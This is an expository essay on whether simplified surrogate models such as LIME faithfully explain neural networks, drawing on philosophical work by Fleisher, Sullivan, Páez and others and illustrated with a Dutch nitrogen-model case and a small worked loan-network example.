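# When a simplified model of a neural network explains it and when it oversimplifies

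## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to explain why machine-learning systems produce the outputs they do. Much of its work concerns deep neural networks. These networks can recognise objects in photographs or diagnose diseases from medical records, but their engineers often cannot say why a given input led to a given output. Many XAI methods build a second, much simpler model that imitates the network. People then study the simple model and draw conclusions about the network.

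A simple model has to leave things out, and it is hard to tell when the omissions matter. In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, a short survey of what philosophers of science had written about these methods, Knoks and Raleigh (2022) called for a principled basis for distinguishing models that usefully simplify a network from those that oversimplify it. The computer scientist Tim Miller had urged the field to learn from research on how people explain things to one another in everyday life. Knoks and Raleigh did not think that "the laymen reports could serve as such basis", but they did not propose an alternative.

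Their own sympathies were mixed. They saw no reason in principle why a simplified model of a network could not give people some genuine understanding of it. They also took seriously the worry that such models produce only pseudo-understanding, where someone believes they have grasped how the network works and has not. That worry will stay pressing, they argued, until there is a better way to tell the legitimate simplifications from the rest. (For some uses they thought a reliable track record would be reason enough to trust a network, with no explanation at all.)

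### Opaque networks and their surrogates

A neural network consists of small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a signal if the sum exceeds a threshold. These steps are simple, but Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, attributes the difficulty of understanding a whole network to its size and training. Some networks already had hundreds of billions of connections when he wrote, and their weights are set not by hand but by a training procedure that adjusts them whenever the network makes a mistake on its training examples.

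A model can be opaque because a company keeps its code secret, or because the person affected by a decision lacks the technical knowledge to read the code. Fleisher, following Jenna Burrell, distinguishes both from the opacity that remains even for the developers. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, give two reasons for this remaining opacity. Scientists may know every parameter of a network and still not understand its behaviour, because they cannot easily match the activity of its neurons to features that people recognise in the data. A network also takes too many steps from input to output for a person to follow in reasonable time, a point the philosopher Paul Humphreys first made about computer simulations.

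Knoks and Raleigh warn that the word "model" causes confusion in this literature because it sometimes means the network and sometimes the simple model of it, so separate names help. The *target network* is the neural network whose behaviour we want to explain. A *surrogate* is a simpler model built to stand in for the target network and explain it. It is usually of a type that a person could write by hand, such as a short linear equation or a decision tree. Using a surrogate is a form of *post hoc explanation*, which means explaining a network after it has been trained, without changing it.

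A global surrogate is meant to match the target network on every input the network can receive. A local surrogate covers only inputs that resemble one particular case, to explain a single decision, such as the refusal of one person's loan. The two can differ a good deal, because a feature that matters greatly across all cases may not matter in a particular one, and vice versa.

Explaining a network is also different from explaining the world. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, calls these the Model-Model question (how does the surrogate represent the network?) and the Model-World question (how does the network represent the thing it classifies?). Fleisher mentions a classifier that could reliably tell pictures of wolves from huskies. A surrogate showed that it did so using the snow in the background. This is a correct account of the classifier, and anyone planning to use the classifier would want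 to know it, but it doesn't explain how wolves differ from huskies. Knoks and Raleigh's request for a principled basis concerns explanations of the network.

### How LIME builds a surrogate

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, revealed the role of the snow. It is one of the most influential methods for building local surrogates, and *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to send inputs to the target network and read its outputs.

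LIME first redescribes the case in terms that a person can read. A text becomes a list of words, each present (1) or absent (0). An image becomes a set of patches, each visible or greyed out. Write x for the original input and x′ for its readable version. The method makes a large number of altered copies of x′ by switching off random selections of the words or patches. It turns each copy z′ back into a full input z and runs the target network f on it to get an output f(z). Copies close to the original then receive more weight than distant ones:

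πₓ(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²)

Here d measures distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g to the weighted results, with a limit on how many words or patches g may use. LIME reports the features with large coefficients in g as important.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a single minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

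G is the family of permitted surrogates. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and for linear surrogates it is the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ πₓ(z)(f(z) − g(z′))². Ω penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in an equation. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, Ω is infinite for any surrogate with more than K features, so surrogates can use at most K. They approximate the solution by selecting K features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fitting the coefficients of those K by least squares.

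LIME deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep the surrogate short enough to read. The formula doesn't determine how much. Someone has to choose K, the width σ, and the readable features. Ribeiro and colleagues held K constant and left other values of K to future work.

Users can learn something even from a crude surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier (not a neural network) to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages, but LIME showed that for one message it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set that would not carry over to other texts, so its test accuracy was not a good reason to trust it.

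Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. If a network labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of visible and hidden patches can express the reason, since the tone is in all of them. And if the network is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They propose estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user. They were less concerned about the randomness of the sampling because they thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this, arguing that sampling around an input is one of several sources of uncertainty in a LIME explanation that users should not overlook.

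The standard measure of how well a surrogate imitates its target network is *fidelity*, the share of a stated set of inputs on which the two give the same output. The set has to be stated because fidelity can change completely from one set to another. A local surrogate may match the network on every nearby input and be useless further away. Reported fidelity is often well below 100 per cent. Sullivan cites tests from 2019 in which the best-performing method only approached 85 per cent agreement with the system it was explaining, and LIME often scored lower. Fidelity is different from accuracy, because a surrogate is supposed to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct outputs.

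### A falsehood that works and one that failed

Scientific practice suggests that a surrogate can be false in places without being bad. Scientists constantly use *idealizations*, deliberate falsehoods in a model that help its users understand what is modelled. Sullivan's example is the map of the London Underground, which not only omits detail but also draws bending tunnels as straight, which helps passengers. Fleisher defends surrogates by arguing that they are idealized models too. Sullivan is more cautious, and she proposes a framework for evaluating idealizations that starts from a contrast between two cases.

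Her successful case is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. The law falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions make almost no difference to the relation between those quantities. Physicists can check this with the virial equation, a more complete equation that adds terms from increasingly accurate descriptions of the particles. Under these conditions, each further term contributes almost nothing. Physicists know which assumption is false and when it makes the law inaccurate, so at high pressure they switch to another equation, such as the van der Waals equation.

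The failed case is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. According to Sullivan, the health institute RIVM built it in 2021 and, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways, and the distortion had to be removed.

RIVM's own account is somewhat different and makes a better example. In *Verkenning afstandsgrens project-specifieke depositieberekeningen*, Roest, van der Maas and colleagues (2021) explain that the 5-kilometre limit applied only when officials calculated the effect of a single project, such as a new road, to grant a permit. RIVM's national monitoring followed traffic emissions across the whole country. The limit was a policy choice, and Roest and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to calculating beyond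 5 kilometres. Calculations for farms and industry had no distance limit.

By their figures, only about 6 per cent of the nitrogen from a low source such as traffic comes down within the first 5 kilometres, so the permit calculation for a road left out the other 94 per cent. More than half travels over 250 kilometres. The cut-off would look harmless to anyone who checked a single distant field, because the deposit of nitrogen oxides per hectare is at least 1,700 times smaller at 5 kilometres than at 50 metres. The omitted total is large because the nitrogen falls on so many distant fields.

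The Dutch government replaced the limit in a way that few people would guess. It chose a single limit of 25 kilometres for permit calculations, whatever the type of source. In the exchange that de Groot and Schouten (2021), in *Vragen van het lid Tjeerd de Groot (D66)*, put on record, the minister of agriculture defended that choice to a member of parliament who had questioned it. The Raad van State (2023), the Dutch Council of State, dates the new limit's arrival in the official calculation software to 20 January 2022. The minister conceded that nitrogen can still come down beyond 25 kilometres, and on Roest and colleagues' figures most of it does, since only 11 per cent of the nitrogen oxides from a low source have come down by 20. The corrected calculation is therefore still false about most of what a road emits. Its main advantage is that roads and farms now face the same rule, which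 the minister gave as one of the reasons for it. (The comparison is still not perfectly even. Ammonia, which barns emit, comes down sooner, with 27 per cent on the ground by 20 kilometres.)

So we cannot tell good simplifications from bad ones by measuring how much they leave out. The old limit was a fault because it distorted the comparison that people were using the calculation to make. In this report, an *oversimplification* is a simplification that drops or distorts something that matters to the conclusions its users draw from it.

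### Why networks are the harder case

In both of Sullivan's cases, somebody could find out what the falsehood concealed. Physicists have the virial equation. RIVM had a second model that kept calculating past 5 kilometres, so Roest and colleagues could calculate how much nitrogen was missing. Knoks and Raleigh argue that we have no such check for neural networks. Someone who builds a simplified model of a physical process or an economy chooses which features to leave out, and so has a reasonable idea of how important they are. With a network, they write, we have no "independent grip" on the thing we are modelling. We want a surrogate because we do not know how the network turns its input into its output, so we cannot say how the surrogate simplifies the network or when the features it ignores might become important.

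Sullivan adds that people who use the gas law generally know enough physics to see where it idealizes, whereas explanations of networks go to many people who know little about machine learning and can't be expected to spot what they leave out.

Neural networks are open to direct study. Every weight is stored in a file, and anyone with access can run the network on any input they like, whereas a physicist has no comparable access to the molecules in a balloon.

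This kind of access lets people find a surrogate's errors wherever they think to look, but they may not know where to look. A network with thirty yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible combinations of them, and a network that takes photographs has far more. Any test of fidelity therefore covers a tiny fraction of the combinations and can miss an unsuspected omission that shows up only in the rest.

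### The loan example

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a network small enough to see in full. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: high income (I), high debt (D) and a flagged postcode (P). The network approves a loan when I = 1, unless D and P are both 1. Two units are enough to do this. The first outputs 1 if D + P exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The second subtracts that output from I and approves the loan if the result exceeds 0.5.

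The surrogate is the rule "approve when income is high".

| I | D | P | Target network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **refuse** | **approve** |

The network and the surrogate disagree only at (I, D, P) = (1, 1, 1), the applicant with a high income, high debt and a flagged postcode. Over the eight possible inputs, the surrogate's fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. Over the bank's actual applicants, fidelity depends on how common this type is. If one applicant in a hundred is of this type, fidelity is 99 per cent. Among high-income applicants whom the network refuses, fidelity is zero, because all of them are of this type.

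The surrogate comes from a standard fitting method and was not designed to fail. If we code approval as 1 and refusal as 0, weight all eight inputs equally, and fit a linear model with a constant term by least squares, the coefficients are 0.75 for income and −0.25 each for debt and postcode. If the model can use only one feature, the best fit uses income, which gives the surrogate's rule, "approve when income is high".

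A local fit around the refused applicant, at (1, 1, 1), gives different coefficients. If an input's weight falls to a quarter with each feature changed, as it does in LIME's formula for a suitable σ, income gets a coefficient of 0.36, while debt and postcode get −0.64 each. A surrogate limited to two features would include debt and postcode and drop income. Both fits approximate the same network and differ only in the weighting and the number of features allowed.

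Anyone can see the omission in the table because there are only eight inputs. A real network has no such table, so people relying on the surrogate would have only the short rule and perhaps a fidelity score. The rule is easy to remember and correctly accounts for every refusal of a low-income applicant, but it leaves out the postcode. Is it a useful simplification of this network or an oversimplification?

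## Can a surrogate that misrepresents a network explain it?

The rule "approve when income is high" misrepresents the loan network in two ways. It gives the wrong answer for one type of applicant, and it uses only income, while the network also uses debt and postcode. Nearly every surrogate has both faults to some degree. Several critics think that surrogates therefore cannot serve as explanations, and that anyone who wants to understand or trust an automated decision should use something else.

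### The case against surrogates

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected in 2019 that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", in a passage that the philosopher Andrés Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*. A surrogate that doesn't match the network on every input is wrong about something, and if it did match, we could let it make the decisions and wouldn't need the network.

The loan example fits her argument. Suppose we add an exception to the surrogate, so that it reads "approve when income is high, unless debt is high and the postcode is flagged". It now agrees with the network on all eight inputs, and the bank no longer needs the network, because a clerk could apply the rule by hand. Without the exception, the surrogate gives a wrong explanation to applicants with high income, high debt and a flagged postcode.

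The first half of the argument works only against global surrogates, though. A local surrogate that matched the network perfectly near one applicant would not make the network unnecessary, because the bank would still need it for everyone else. The surrogate would not be wrong either, as long as its users knew how far they could rely on it.

Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen were more worried about how surrogates affect their readers. Writing in *Science* in 2021, they opposed a legal requirement to attach explanations to neural networks in health care. In the passage that Fleisher quotes, they argue that a surrogate gives a rationale for the network's output that need not be the actual reason for it or have any causal connection with it. Readers falsely believe they understand the network better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". A doctor who wrongly thinks she understands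 the network may be worse off than one who knows she doesn't, because the first doctor sees less reason to be careful.

A surrogate can mislead people even when its output is correct. For example, an applicant might have a low income, high debt and a flagged postcode. The network and the surrogate both refuse her, so a fidelity test counts her case as a success. She concludes that her income was the problem, finds a better-paid job and applies again. The network refuses her again, because high debt and a flagged postcode are enough for a refusal at any income. Her low income was sufficient for the first refusal, but she was wrong to think that raising it would change the decision.

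According to Knoks and Raleigh's summary of a 2021 paper, the philosopher Juan Durán holds that an explanation must give us genuine knowledge of why something is so. Ptolemy's astronomy fails that test. It had the planets travel on small circles whose centres travelled around the Earth, which reproduced the way a planet sometimes seems to reverse its course across the sky. But the planets do not move like that, so the circles cannot explain why they seem to turn back. Durán thinks typical surrogates have the same flaw. They may reproduce a network's outputs without giving any knowledge of where the outputs come from, and because they are so easy to follow, they create a "false sense of explainability". He also requires a formal link between surrogate and network, such as a similarity of structure. Tailoring the surrogate to its audience does not help, because what a patient, for example,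 needs to hear is a separate question from what makes an explanation correct. Knoks and Raleigh agree with him about that.

In a 2021 paper on medical AI, Durán and Karin Jongsma ask why anyone should believe the explaining method. Someone without technical training sees a heatmap, an image with bright patches over the parts of a scan that supposedly mattered, and believes it shows how the network reached its output. For all she knows, the program that drew the heatmap is as opaque as the network. If she needs an explanation before she can trust the network, she seems to need one for that program too.

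LIME partly answers this because its steps are few and public, and Fleisher points out that its developers understand them well. But someone can know how LIME builds a surrogate without knowing whether the surrogate is right about a particular network, and the person looking at the heatmap usually knows neither.

### Trust by track record

Durán and Jongsma recommend asking whether the network is reliable instead of asking for an explanation. On their view, called computational reliabilism, we are justified in believing a system's predictions if they come from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. According to Knoks and Raleigh, Durán and Jongsma would accept four kinds of evidence for this reliability: verification methods, robustness analysis (testing the system under a range of conditions), a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Durán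 and Jongsma add that a trustworthy prediction is not enough to make it permissible to act on it. Babic and colleagues similarly want regulators to insist on reliable performance.

We trust many things we can't explain. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, note that people may trust a system because of its past performance or the reputation of those who promote it. This seems fine when the stakes are low. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of book and film recommendations, where understanding the system isn't worth the effort.

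A record covers only past inputs, however, and future ones may differ. Knoks and Raleigh think the risk is small for a network that examines standardized scans of one organ, and much higher where inputs vary more. This worry is Páez's main reason for rejecting reliability as a sole basis for trust. Engineers use the term *dataset shift* when the data a system receives in use differ from the data its developers used to train and test it. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" had a good record too. Páez concludes that we need some grasp of how a system works to be confident that its patterns will hold in new data. Robustness analysis might provide some of that confidence, but Knoks and Raleigh call it a promissory note for now, because it is unclear which conditions to vary when testing a neural network.

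Defenders of surrogates have the same problem, because a fidelity score is also a track record. The loan surrogate scored 99 per cent because the type of applicant it gets wrong made up only one in a hundred. If the bank opens a branch where that type makes up thirty in a hundred, the surrogate's fidelity there will be 70 per cent, even though neither the surrogate nor the network has changed.

A loan applicant also can't tell from a network's good record why the bank refused her, such as whether her postcode counted against her. Fleisher argues that people who lose a loan, a job or their freedom through a decision are owed the moral reasons for it, and that those reasons must be both true and understandable to them. Páez adds that when a system does harm, we can't use its past accuracy to decide who is at fault. So a track record can sometimes replace an explanation when we are deciding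 whether to believe a prediction, but not when we are deciding whether someone was treated fairly.

### Using a readable model instead

Rudin recommends avoiding opaque networks wherever possible. She argues that for many tasks a readable model, such as a decision tree or a linear formula, is about as accurate as a neural network. Nobody then needs a surrogate, because people can read the model that makes the decisions. Fleisher accepts that where a readable model is about as accurate, we have strong reason to use it.

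Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), describes three older comparisons of simple and opaque models, all on tabular data (the kind that fits in a spreadsheet). In one, from 2015, Letham, Rudin and colleagues predicted strokes with short lists of if-then rules. The lists did about as well as a support vector machine, a common type of opaque classifier, and not substantially worse than a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

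In 2017, Jung and colleagues studied decisions to release or detain defendants awaiting trial, using data on 165,000 cases. A checklist with only two items, the defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court, performed as well as a random forest that could use 64 features. Their method also performed comparably to opaque models in 22 other kinds of decision. The same year, Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted the risk of diabetes. The tree beat other simple models but did worse than the forest.

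These results are limited evidence, because in each case the people who devised the simple method also ran the comparison, the competing models were mostly random forests, and methods for tabular data have improved since 2017. They show that a very short rule can sometimes match an opaque model, but not how often it would match the best one available today. A bank doesn't need a general answer, because it can fit a simple model to its own data, compare it with the network, and use the network only if the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of clarity. In the loan example there is no gain, since the rule with the exception does everything the network does.

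A rule list or decision tree can still be hard to read. Páez cites Zachary Lipton's point that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Replacing a network also does not explain its past decisions. An applicant whom the old network refused last year can't learn why from the new checklist.

For some tasks, there is nothing to replace the network with. Fleisher mentions image recognition and translation as areas where developers find neural networks much more accurate. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are an extreme case. Nobody knows how to write a decision tree that translates a contract or summarises a patient's medical notes. For such tasks, Rudin's argument leaves a choice between doing without the network and using one we cannot read.

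Her advice can still help with part of such a task. Suppose a bank wants a language model to read applicants' letters and bank statements and decide who gets a loan. The bank could instead use the model to extract each applicant's income and debts, then use a checklist to make the decision from those figures. An applicant could check the figures against her own records and follow the decision line by line. If the model had misread a figure, she could spot the error, though she still wouldn't know why the model made it.

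### Fleisher's reply

Surrogates therefore remain worth defending, at least for the networks that we can't replace. Fleisher begins his defence by turning the sceptics' complaint into an argument with three premises:

- P1: A surrogate does not compute the same function as the network.
- P2: A surrogate does not match the network's outputs perfectly.
- P3: If a surrogate has both of these faults, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
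- Conclusion: Surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Babic and colleagues concluded that the understanding was fake. Fleisher deliberately gives the sceptics a weaker conclusion, that it is too slight to be useful, which is easier to defend and would still be damaging. He accepts P1 and P2, the latter partly for Rudin's reason that a perfect surrogate would make the network unnecessary, but argues against P3.

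Fleisher needs an account of understanding to attack it. He proposes that you understand why something happened if you accept an explanation of it and can use that explanation. An explanation consists of information about causal patterns, which are regularities, possibly with exceptions, in what happens to one thing when we change another. He presents this as one way to achieve understanding and leaves open that there are others.

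On this account, even a very false model can provide understanding. Fleisher borrows an example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. It is puzzling how such generosity could survive natural selection. Biologists model it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in the long run by helping those who help in return. The model falsely assumes that bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and live in an infinitely large population. These assumptions remove the chance effects of inheritance and small populations, so that biologists can see the long-term benefit of returning favours.

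If this model can help us understand bats, then a model isn't disqualified just because it is false and works differently from the thing it models. But the loan surrogate might be false in a less helpful way. Fleisher offers three signs that a falsehood is an idealization and not a mere distortion, and argues that LIME surrogates have all three. He treats the signs as evidence, which other facts can override, and counts them in a model's favour only if it already succeeds by ordinary standards, such as fitting the data and making good predictions.

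*Simplification.* An idealization makes a model simple enough to grasp. LIME clearly meets this criterion, since a person could compute its linear equations with pen and paper, and users see only a bar chart or a partly greyed-out picture. Fleisher concedes that simplicity proves little by itself, because anyone can easily create a very simple model that is obviously false. In the loan example, the rule "refuse everyone" is even simpler than our surrogate and agrees with the network on five of the eight inputs (62.5 per cent), but it explains nothing.

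An idealization can also *flag* a factor as unimportant by giving it a value that is plainly false. The ideal gas law assumes that particles do not interact, which physicists take as a signal that the interactions are too small to matter. Fleisher reads LIME's outputs in the same way. If LIME greys out everything in a photograph except the cat's face, it has set the influence of the rest to zero. On this reading, the rest may have influenced the network a little, but it was not an important *difference-maker*, a factor whose change would change the output we want to explain.

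Here the comparison with physics is weaker than Fleisher suggests. He considers one difference, that the ideal gas law can be derived as a special case of a fuller theory and a LIME surrogate cannot. He replies that flagging doesn't require such a derivation, which seems right. Sullivan raises a bigger difficulty, which is that some users can't spot what a surrogate leaves out. If a surrogate doesn't mention postcodes, a loan applicant won't know that the network uses them and will probably assume it doesn't.

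LIME may also leave out a feature even if it matters to the network, because every feature beyond the user's chosen limit gets a weight of zero. The loan surrogate left out debt and postcode only because we allowed it a single feature.

*Focusing.* The bat model leaves out factors that matter so that biologists can concentrate on one pattern. Fleisher thinks LIME does this by using only inputs close to the case being explained. Its users want to know which small changes would alter the decision. A loan applicant gains more from learning that a slightly higher income would get her the loan than from learning that an enormous change in her existing debts would.

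The loan example supports him on this point. The two-feature local fit around the refused high-income applicant, which dropped income, starts each applicant at a score of 1.31 and subtracts 0.64 for high debt and 0.64 for a flagged postcode. If a score above 0.5 counts as approval, this surrogate approves everyone except people with both high debt and a flagged postcode. It is badly wrong about people on low incomes, and its fidelity over all eight inputs is 62.5 per cent, the same as for "refuse everyone". Yet the refused applicant can learn from it what she wants to know, which is that with her income she would get the loan if she paid off her debt. The income rule has higher fidelity but doesn't help her, because it wrongly predicts that the bank approved her application.

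But a factor omitted for flagging makes no important difference, while a factor omitted for focusing may make a large one. LIME's output looks the same in both cases, so the reader can't tell whether a missing feature is safe to ignore or will matter as soon as her circumstances change. For example, if the refused applicant pays off her debt and then loses her job, her income will matter even though the explanation left it out.

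### Understanding that does not require truth

Páez also defends surrogates, but he concedes more to the sceptics. In the 2019 paper he agrees with Durán that an explanation must be true, since otherwise we would have to say that Ptolemy explained the motion of the planets. He infers that nobody can explain the decisions of an opaque network in the traditional sense. He argues that the field should aim instead at understanding, which can rest on falsehoods as long as they are "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

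Many philosophers would object that understanding why something happened requires truth as well. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man believes vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring, so he doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, and relativity has replaced it, but it would be odd to say the engineer therefore can't understand why the bridge fell.

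Both examples seem right to me, but they describe different errors, and a single surrogate can contain both. For an applicant with a low income, no debt and an ordinary postcode, the income rule is like Newton's physics, because what it leaves out does not affect her case. For the applicant with a high income whom the network refused, any explanation based on income is like the story about vandals. Páez has shown that some falsehoods are compatible with understanding, but to tell whether a particular one is, we would need to know what the surrogate has left out.

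Páez also overstates how hard it is to give a true account of a network. In *Axe the X in XAI* he claims that nobody can verify the values inside a network, partly because many different sets of values would produce equivalent networks. That is a problem for someone trying to infer the values from the training data, but the bank has its network's particular values on file, so a complete record of the calculation would be true. He is more convincing when he says that even someone who could see all the values would struggle to say what each input contributed, since the effect of changing one input depends on the others. In the loan network, for example, high debt matters only for applicants with a high income and a flagged postcode.

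Páez and Fleisher disagree about which surrogates to defend. Fleisher's main example is LIME. Páez thinks that local methods like LIME cannot provide understanding by themselves, because people who change an input and watch the output learn only isolated correlations. They need what he calls *objectual understanding*, a rough picture of how the whole system's parts depend on one another, to reason about what would have happened in other circumstances. He therefore prefers global surrogates, and his 2024 paper focuses on ones simple enough for non-experts, such as short rule lists and small decision trees. He calls these *toy surrogate models*, after the very simple toy models that scientists use.

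Páez argues that toy surrogates fit neither of the standard kinds of idealization. Scientists introduce *Galilean* idealizations to make a calculation manageable, and hope to remove them when computers or mathematics improve. Nobody can do that with a toy surrogate, because removing all its simplifications would give us the network again. *Aristotelian* idealizations strip a phenomenon down to the few factors that produce it. Páez denies that toy surrogates do this either. The methods that generate them can yield many equally accurate models that rely on different features, which machine-learning researchers call the Rashomon effect, and these models cannot all rely on the true set of factors.

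It appears even in the loan example. These three rules all agree with the network on seven of the eight inputs:

| Surrogate | The input it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Approve when income is high | High income, high debt, flagged postcode |
| Approve when income is high and debt is low | High income, high debt, ordinary postcode |
| Approve when income is high and the postcode is ordinary | High income, low debt, flagged postcode |

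The table suggests that there is a ground truth for surrogates, although Páez concludes that there is none and that their value has to lie in what they enable people to do. Comparing each rule with the network's outputs shows exactly which applicant the rule gets wrong. The rules tie on fidelity, so their fidelity scores can't be used to choose between them. The choice matters because a bank facing complaints about its treatment of certain postcodes could publish the rule about debt, report its fidelity honestly, and never mention postcodes.

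Páez does require a toy surrogate to approximate the network "to a reasonable degree", and its makers to test with users whether people can interpret it. In 2019 he also required surrogates to come with sufficient information about their limitations, a condition that the bank's rule about debt would fail. But he does not say what degree of approximation is reasonable, which is a large part of what Knoks and Raleigh were asking.

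His most useful suggestion is to test understanding by what people can do. Someone who understands a system should be able to say how it would respond if things were different. By that standard, the evidence he cites is mixed, even for the kind of explanation he favours. In a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people who received rules explaining a system's advice became better at identifying the factor behind it, but not at predicting its advice in new situations.

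People can also change a system's output without changing what they care about. In Páez's example, a patient could learn from the diabetes study's decision tree that lower cholesterol and less tobacco would move her into the low-risk group. Whether those changes would also make her less likely to develop diabetes depends on whether the random forest picked up real causes, and Páez grants that a toy surrogate can't provide that information.

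### How far the reply gets

Fleisher and Páez are right that falsehood alone does not disqualify a surrogate. If it did, it would also disqualify the ideal gas law and the model of the bats, which very few people would accept. The sceptics need to show that surrogates are false in a way that matters to the explanation.

P3, however, claims only that a surrogate with both faults *probably* fails to provide significant understanding, so a few good surrogates would not refute it. Fleisher would have to show that such surrogates tend to succeed, but he leaves open whether successful uses are relatively rare at the moment. He admits that in many current uses these methods do not seem to produce well-supported models. Different methods often disagree about the same decision, and people can deliberately manipulate some of them. His argument therefore defeats the claim that surrogates must fail *because*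 they are false and work differently from the network, but most of them may fail anyway.

Sullivan makes a similar objection. In her view, Fleisher has shown what LIME aims to do but not that it succeeds, and she proposes her own tests for whether it does. The loan surrogate supports her objection. It is simple, gives debt and postcode a weight of zero, and concentrates on one real pattern, the effect of income. It also fits the data well, at least for the bank's usual applicants. So it has all of Fleisher's signs, yet it gives the wrong answer for every high-income applicant whom the network refuses.

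Fleisher anticipates the worry that we can't check a surrogate against a network we don't understand. He replies that science is in roughly the same position. We know about the evolution of bats or the behaviour of subatomic particles only through models, and we judge those models by how well they fit and predict. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty. It also means that each surrogate, like each scientific model, needs its own evidence, and the general success of idealization in science can't stand in for it. Fleisher seems to accept this, since he writes in a conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, that certain idealizations will suit a particular network and audience, depending on the benefits they bring.

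His own view of what we owe people sets one limit on how much falsehood is acceptable. He writes that if a bank tells an applicant it refused her because her income was too low, her income must be what drove the decision. A developer looking for faults in a network can accept a surrogate that is wrong about a few cases, but an applicant can't accept one that is wrong about her own.

Knoks and Raleigh hold roughly this view. They side with Fleisher and Páez, whom they call Optimists, on the question of principle, but do not think this answers the Pessimists' fear of pseudo-understanding in any particular case.

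## Dropping only what makes no difference

To judge whether a surrogate oversimplifies, we need to know which of its falsehoods matter. According to the philosopher Michael Strevens, a scientific model may leave out or distort a factor only if that factor makes no difference to what we want to explain. We can apply the same criterion to surrogates. The ideal gas law meets it at low pressure, but the Dutch permit calculation for roads did not.

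Strevens also describes how to find the factors that matter. As Sullivan presents his view, modellers remove or distort features as long as the event they want to explain still follows from what is left. Whatever they cannot remove is a difference-maker, and they can misrepresent the rest.

Suppose the bank approves an applicant with a high income, low debt and an ordinary postcode, so that (I, D, P) = (1, 0, 0). We have the network's weights, so we can calculate whether the approval follows from any given set of facts about her. We can drop her debt, because the network approves anyone with a high income and an ordinary postcode. We then have to keep her postcode, because the network refuses high earners who have both high debt and a flagged postcode. If we drop her postcode first, we have to keep her low debt instead, for the same reason. Either way, we need two facts to guarantee the approval,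 and the surrogate, "approve when income is high", includes only one.

### Sullivan's framework and its three rules

Fleisher thinks that LIME already idealizes in this way, because its surrogates have his three signs. Sullivan's framework, which she calls SIDEs, is a way to check whether a method succeeds. It has five parts:

- the *purpose* of the explanation, such as understanding a decision or learning how to reverse it
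- the *idealization practice*, meaning the kind of simplification involved and the reasons for thinking it legitimate
- the *ideals* behind that practice, which for Strevens are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers
- the *rules* that turn those ideals into a test
- the *explanation that users see*, which should not mislead them about what it omits.

An idealization fails if it falls short on any part, or if the parts don't fit together. Sullivan adopts Strevens's view as a working hypothesis but allows that another kind of idealization might suit networks better.

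She thinks the rules need the most new work, and she proposes three. Here f stands for the target network, g for the surrogate, X for all the features of an input, and R for the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant.

- *Map*: f(x) = g(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination*: f(X − Y) = f(X) for every set of features Y ⊆ R.
- *Prob*: P(rule(x)) > t for every x, where "rule" is either of the other two and t is a threshold.

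Map requires the surrogate to match the network's output on every input. The loan surrogate fails on the applicant at (1, 1, 1). Almost every global surrogate would fail too, and Rudin pointed out that one that passed could replace the network. Sullivan also thinks map is too weak, because a surrogate can match the outputs without naming the right features. If all the bank's high earners happened to hold premium accounts and nobody else did, the rule "approve holders of premium accounts" would match the network's decisions as well as the income rule does, even though the network has no information about accounts.

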